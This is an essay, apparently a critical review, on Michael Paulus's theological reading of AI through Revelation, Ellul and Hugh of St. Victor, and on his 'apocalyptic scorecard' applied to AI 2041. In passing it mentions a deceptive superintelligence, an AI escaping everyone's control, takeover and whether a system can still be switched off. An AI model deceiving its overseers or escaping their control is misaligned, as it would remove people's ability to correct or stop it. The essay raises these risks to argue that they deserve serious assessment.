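In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) draws a conclusion from the likeness between AI stories and scripture that Paulus doesn't, which is that policymakers can give warnings of AI catastrophe less weight. Thelot finds that in both, a flawed world receives a prophecy, passes through upheaval, comes close to destruction, and reaches utopia after a rescue. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment, the problem of getting a machine's goals to match human ones, and a deceptive superintelligence plays the Antichrist. Thelot considers the warnings interesting mainly for the "repressed ancient anxieties" behind them.

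That doesn't follow, just as it didn't for Kurzweil's hopes, and one of Thelot's own examples helps show why. Thelot illustrates the rescue in a secular story with scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so an astronomer who predicted an impact could be right even if the announcement sounded biblical. A government that ignored the calculation because it resembled an apocalyptic story would be making a serious mistake.

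Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. Their failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who calculates the date from scripture, but it has much less bearing on predictions made by other methods. The list also could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would be alive to add it.

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, calls this kind of attack on an idea "genealogical undermining" in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He sees plenty of religious ancestry in the AI debate. Some medieval theologians, troubled by a God of unlimited power, distinguished the ways God had acted from the much wider range of ways God could act. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He still thinks the risks are "very real".

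Moynihan draws on an older dispute about progress. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was just secularised eschatology, the theology of last things and the world's final purpose. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that had filled a gap left by Christianity, and that it went wrong when people expected it to answer all the old questions. Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening to existential risk. He considers the idea sound, but people may stretch it to meet religious needs, such as by expecting an aligned AI to settle every human disagreement for good. On this view, knowing where an idea came from helps us see where people are likely to exaggerate it.

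A belief's origins can count against it more when nothing else supports it. If someone fears AI only because they grew up with sermons about Judgement Day, learning this should weaken the fear, though it wouldn't show that AI is safe. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument has reasons that don't depend on the sermons, and a critic has to address those reasons.

The likeness also fails in what follows the catastrophe. Moynihan distinguishes an apocalypse, in which the moral order of the universe finally triumphs, from extinction, in which the universe continues with nobody left to value anything. Thelot describes the cataclysm as "necessary for the arrival of paradise", but people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe don't expect paradise to follow one. This is a problem for Paulus too, because Babylon's fall in Revelation makes room for a better city and leaves people to mourn the musicians,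 while human extinction would leave no one to mourn or to live in a new city.

Paulus draws a more careful conclusion from the resemblance than Thelot does. He takes it as a reason to ask what people hope for and to go back to the original texts, neither of which requires the warnings to be false. In practice, though, both writers end up looking at much the same things. Thelot argues that the warnings deserve less weight before turning from superintelligence to faulty facial recognition and biased hiring software, while Paulus turns from Hawking to the data his vacuum collects without making any such argument. Focusing on privacy is reasonable if extinction is very unlikely or very distant, so his choice depends on a forecast, and the only forecast he offers is Mitchell's.

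### A reply on his behalf

Paulus hasn't answered this objection, but his reading of *R.U.R.* suggests a good reply, though it is a reconstruction. Even if the argument about loss of control is correct, people would still have to build the dangerous machine. They might keep building it after they understood the danger, because their competitors would otherwise get there first and too many livelihoods depended on the work. This is Čapek's "terrible machinery", which must not stop. On this view, people lose control of the industry before they lose control of any machine, and an engineer who solved the technical problem would still be working inside a system that nobody could slow down. Understanding how the catastrophe might happen would require asking what the builders hope for and who profits, as Paulus already does with Amazon.

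This reply makes his approach useful whether the risk is one in ten or one in a thousand. But it would also require him to treat "AI will destroy us" as a claim that might be true, rather than as an extreme to avoid. A critic in the magazine Arc does this with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. The critic strongly rejects their hope that humans will one day re-engineer themselves, but finds it hard to say whether the two writers are right about the danger and thinks it would be unwise to dismiss them. Paulus could say all of this without changing his account of Revelation.

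## What does Paulus want in place of these stories?

Paulus wants people to make technology as though some of it might last. He develops this view mostly in opposition to Jacques Ellul, who thought none of it could last.

### The quarrel with Ellul

In the late 1940s Ellul began two books that he later described as written in counterpoint. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is a sociological study of "technique", his term for every method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out for the greatest efficiency. An office procedure counts as much as a machine. He argued that these methods had combined into a force that followed its own course and that nobody could guide, though he thought war, a mass revolt or an act of God might disrupt it. In the theological companion, *The Meaning of the City* (1970 in English), he put his hope in God alone.

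In Genesis, Cain kills his brother and then builds the first city. Haskett (2018), in *Ellul's City in Scripture and Poetry*, explains that Ellul saw this city as Cain's refusal to rely on God's protection. God had condemned Cain to wander but gave him a protective mark, and Cain built a secure place of his own instead of relying on it. Ellul thought every later city-builder had the same purpose. He thought people could not reform their cities, so God would have to replace them, and between the old cities and New Jerusalem "There is no continuity."

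In a 2019 Patheos post named after Ellul's book *The Meaning of the City*, Paulus calls the book "both stimulating and unsatisfying." He likes Ellul's picture of the city as a system of many agents with a will of its own, and compares it to an ancient form of AI. But he thinks Ellul condemns too much, because Cain's descendants also produced music and metalworking, which Paulus counts as blessings. He adds that God is stronger than the city, even if the city is stronger than the people who built it. In another post, *Fear and Loathing in the Technological City*, he complains that Ellul let total human depravity eclipse irresistible grace, though both doctrines belong to Ellul's own Reformed tradition.

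Paulus prefers the approach of Charles Williams, the English novelist and lay theologian. Williams distinguished a "Way of Rejection", which renounces all images of God, from a way of affirmation, which approaches God through them. In his 2019 paper *From the City to the Cloud*, Paulus associates Ellul with rejection and follows Williams in choosing affirmation, treating technological work as a means of taking part in new creation.

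Other readers have found a less severe Ellul. Goddard, in *Ellul and Theology*, summarises the same book as describing how God "embraces and adopts" the human work of rebellion and makes it the heart of the new creation. Fasching, in *Ellul and Utopia*, quotes a passage in which Babel, once people stop treating it as sacred, "becomes the city of the living God". As Haskett points out, Ellul followed his long condemnation of cities by telling Christians, "But it is in these cities we must live", and he quoted Jeremiah's advice to the exiles in Babylon to seek the city's welfare.

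These readings narrow the dispute but don't end it. God could adopt the idea of a city, which was a human invention, and still build a new one without using anything people had made. Ellul seems to have believed this, since he also wrote that New Jerusalem "is not a work of our hands", whereas Paulus wants some of what people have made to survive.

### The evidence in Revelation

Paulus's main evidence is the verse in which rulers bring "the glory and the honor of the nations" into New Jerusalem. In a 2018 Patheos post on the city, he imagined the best technology of every age among these gifts. He concluded that technology was "part of God's plan" and not, as the critic Neil Postman believed, merely a product of hubris. Paulus is more careful in the later lecture. He expects some technologies to perish with Babylon, and says only that autonomous artificial agents "may be glorified" if they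 escape condemnation. The verse can support this more cautious claim, but John doesn't list the gifts, and glory and honour could mean homage instead of goods.

Paulus also relies on the present tense of "Behold, I am making all things new". A commentary by Bruce Metzger, which deSilva revised, takes the tense to suggest that God is renewing things "here and now". Paulus grants that the words refer primarily to the final transformation. They also come just after John has seen the first heaven and the first earth pass away, so the "now" may belong to the vision, and Ellul could cite the same chapter for his side. The tense is a hint at best, and Paulus's case depends much more on Wright's view that the new creation began with the resurrection. Anyone who accepts that view already has a reason to read the verb as Paulus does.

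### Hugh of St. Victor's three kinds of work

Paulus turns to Hugh of St. Victor, a twelfth-century theologian in Paris, to explain how a human tool could share in what God is doing, since neither verse does. He had already said in the 2019 post, three years before the lecture, that he found Hugh more helpful than Ellul, and he gives his reasons in his 2024 essay.

According to Paulus, Hugh distinguished the work of God, the work of nature and the work of the artificer. God creates nature out of nothing. Human beings are part of nature and make new things out of existing ones, often so badly that they deform what God had formed. God's work in Christ then transforms natural and artificial things alike. Hugh therefore believed that human tools and technical knowledge had a constructive part in this transformation. Paulus extends the argument to AI, which he hopes may take part in new creation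 "when it is connected with the work of a greater agent".

Hugh's scheme is harder to extend to AI than it looks. He knew the technologies of farming, commerce and medicine, such as the plough, which does nothing until someone uses it. Paulus's subject is artificial agency, and the scheme has no obvious place for a worker that is also an artifact. The intentions of its users could connect AI with God's work if it is a tool, but if it is partly an agent, something else would have to, and Paulus doesn't explain what.

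### Three revolutions and five headings

None of this shows which technologies belong to which city, so Paulus offers a practical set of questions he calls an apocalyptic scorecard. He takes the first three of its five headings from a very long history of how people have used information.

Like Floridi, Paulus thinks we are living through an information revolution, and he identifies three earlier ones. Between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* became able to reflect on information instead of reacting to it automatically. People could plan, tell stories and imagine a different world, and they could also mislead one another. After agriculture began some 12,000 years ago, they founded cities, whose courts, markets and temples let large groups pursue goals that no individual could manage. About 5,000 years ago they began to write, and by the second millennium BCE they had libraries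 for selecting and keeping texts. Paulus calls the gains from these three revolutions attention, agency and knowledge.

The present revolution is one of automation, and he thinks it threatens all three. Companies use AI to compete for people's attention, which in the long run may weaken people's ability to decide what they want. People build systems that begin to control and constrain them. Software can spread deceptions and distractions automatically. He reads Genesis as an early warning about some of these dangers. He takes the Eden story to mean that human intelligence should not be autonomous, and he reads Babel as a criticism of self-serving power, whereas Ellul read it as a condemnation of cities. The history is extremely compressed, but the questions would be worth asking even if parts of it were wrong.

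The other two headings come from what Paulus thinks Revelation can offer, which includes an "ethical minimum" for judging technologies and strategies for resisting and reforming unjust ones. The five headings cover the following questions:

1. Reflective attention: what ultimate hopes and goals does the system serve, are these critical, diverse and participatory enough, and can people keep reflecting on them and refining them?
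2. Structural agency: how do people act together to reach shared goals, and does anyone continually check that the AI enhances human agency and doesn't inhibit it?
3. Knowledge augmentation: are people growing in knowledge and seeking wisdom, and does the AI support this?
4. Ethical foundation: does the system advance political, economic and social justice, and peace?
5. Reformation: what practices help people to shape their attention and agency "with, against, and beyond" the system, and how can they reject, reform or resist it when it fails?

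The "scorecard" has no points or weights, and no result would count as a pass, so it is closer to the agenda of a good meeting.

### Trying it out on *AI 2041*

Paulus tests the scorecard on *AI 2041* (2021), a book of ten stories by the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, written with the AI expert Kai-Fu Lee. Lee concludes that AI "will open the door to a radiant future for humanity", and claims that in each story human qualities such as a sense of justice and faith in human agency "always saved the day". Paulus applies the scorecard's first three headings and is not convinced.

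Paulus finds some reflective attention in the stories, but the characters reflect alone and AI mostly gets in their way. In "The Golden Elephant", an insurance app discourages a character from a relationship with someone it rates as too risky based on biased data. In "Gods Behind the Masks", deepfakes trap another character in a world of deception.

Under structural agency, Paulus objects that people hand more and more of their responsibilities to machines. In "The Job Savior", people struggle to find meaning and dignity as their work disappears. In "The Holy Driver", the remaining work seems to exist only until AI can do it too. Even in "Isle of Happiness" and "Dreaming of Plenitude", where AI is supposed to help people flourish, Paulus finds no shared place for thinking about ethics or forming character. Lee admits that a universal move to plenty would take an "improbable shift" by corporations,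 unlikely cooperation between nations, and an end to greed and vanity. "Quantum Genocide", the story about autonomous weapons, also leaves the problem of war unsolved, and to Paulus all of this looks like a return to Babel.

On knowledge augmentation, Paulus complains that the stories have no libraries. Printed books become important only after the digital society collapses, and education is mostly training for whatever jobs are left. "Twin Sparrows" comes closest to what he wants. Its estranged twins combine their perspectives and their personal AIs, and one compares them to two frogs in separate wells, each seeing a small piece of sky. Paulus likes the idea of connecting the wells but can't find the shared resources that would let a whole society do it.

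An author can leave libraries out of a short story without implying that the characters' world has none, though it is unsurprising that Paulus, a librarian, notices their absence. His criticism works better against Lee, who draws a general conclusion from the stories. Human agency succeeds in these plots because the author wrote them that way, and Paulus is right to ask which institutions would make such endings likely outside fiction.

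Paulus doesn't work through ethical foundation or reformation, the headings under which one would ask who could make the insurer in "The Golden Elephant" change its app. He does end by hoping that groups such as AI and Faith will help develop AI that advances justice. He presumably takes the exercise further in "Assessing Real and Imagined AI", chapter 6 of the 2023 book.

### The library as a place to practise

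*Hope in the Library* (2026) is about libraries, the institution Paulus found missing from *AI 2041*. Its chapters include "Library 2041" and "The Apocalyptic Imagination". Paulus divides the main argument into three parts, on libraries as sources of hope, signs of hope and structures for hope. As archives they preserve memory, as sites of anticipation they help people imagine a future, and as places of action they cultivate "our attention and agency", as he puts it in Hays's interview. The scorecard's first two headings also cover attention and agency. In the book's abstract, Paulus presents libraries as human-scaled institutions that can counterbalance "impersonal and automated systems".

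Paulus had this idea long before the book. In *Libraries and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2015), he looked at libraries in imagined catastrophes, from Revelation to Mary Shelley and Margaret Atwood, and called these libraries "signs of and structures for hope".

He also had a professional reason to write it. He told Hays that when he became a librarian at the start of the century, he kept coming across "replacement narratives" in which the internet would replace libraries and digital resources would replace print. He thought his colleagues were emphasising change without enough continuity. His complaint about Ellul, who thought God would replace the city, is very similar, though Paulus doesn't make the connection himself. His evidence is that libraries got through earlier changes in technology by developing new human practices to go with them.

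The practices at Creighton are fairly ordinary. According to The Creightonian's *Creighton libraries lead AI literacy*, librarians teach students to verify what AI tells them, look for bias, and understand why a research tool that uses vetted databases is less likely than a general chatbot to invent things. Yvonne Dooley, the head of research and instruction, said the biggest challenge was "trying to get faculty to let us in those classrooms". Creighton University says the Institute for Adaptive Intelligence, which Paulus directs, is meant to support interdisciplinary courses, workshops and public partnerships. His next book will propose a framework for meaningful work with AI.

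This teaching is useful, but it mostly reaches people who use AI rather than those who decide how to build it. In his interview with AI and Faith, Paulus described three possible responses to a technology: rejecting it, accepting it reluctantly, or "proactive design", which means recognising the harms and working towards something better. He favours the last. A student who can spot an invented citation is better equipped to reject a tool or put up with it, but proactive design also needs people at companies like Amazon to ask Paulus's questions before a product exists. In the lecture, he gives them no particular reason to do so.

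### How bad, and how likely?

Suppose a company consulted the public widely about a new AI system, shared the profits fairly, taught its users a great deal and paid for classes on how to live with it. The system would do well under all five headings. If it also had a one in a hundred chance of escaping everyone's control, the company could keep most of its answers the same, because Paulus never asks how likely or how severe a disaster would be. A takeover would obviously inhibit human agency, his second heading, but so does a distracting phone app, and he provides no way to compare them.

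Paulus says that the scorecard follows an approach called "integral futures", whose elements he lists in a note to the lecture. Critical analysis, cultural imagination and participation all appear in his questions. Oddly, the scorecard has no question about another element on the list, "predictive or probable futures", which use quantitative data, forecasting surveys and trend analysis.

Under the fifth heading, Paulus already writes about "when" AI systems fail, not if, and he wants people to know how they could resist. A developer who took this seriously before releasing a system would also have to ask whether anybody could still switch it off. Paulus could easily add that question, and nothing in his theology rules it out. At least one of his admirers seems to have it in mind. In an endorsement for Paulus's 2023 book, the theologian Ron Cole-Turner called AI a "runaway" and found hints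 of hope that "perhaps, just perhaps," people would learn to control it.

### Using it without the Christian hope

The publisher's description of the 2023 book keeps the lecture's wording about new creation. In the abstract in Seattle Pacific's repository, Paulus instead writes of "a better world" and leaves out the word "Christian" before "apocalyptic imagination". The book's early readers included the theologians Elaine Graham, who reviewed *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* in the journal *Theology* in 2023, and Brent Waters, who in another endorsement recommended it to anyone who wants to think "theologically and ethically" about AI.

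But a reader with no theology can use most of the scorecard. None of the questions mentions God, and Paulus finds the same commitments in secular work such as Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, a study of how software can reinforce racism. The formative practices include worship and prayer for Christians, and other people could substitute their own. In the 2024 essay, he also says that anyone can take hope from the variety of people and organisations now working on AI's ethical problems, while Christians have additional, theological reasons to think that some of this work will help transform the world.

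His standard of judgement is harder for others to adopt. Paulus asks whether a system's goals are critical, diverse and participatory. This tests how people chose the goals, but a large and varied group can still agree on something terrible. Paulus can then compare the goals with New Jerusalem. Someone who doesn't accept that vision as authoritative will need another account of justice, and their judgement will depend mostly on that account.

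The assurance that good work will last depends entirely on Paulus's reading of Revelation. A Christian who shares that reading can believe that God will keep what was good in a technology even after the society that made it has fallen. Someone without that belief might do the same work for the sake of a better world, knowing that the world may not improve and that a large enough catastrophe would destroy everything the work achieved. That person has even more reason to ask how likely such a catastrophe is.
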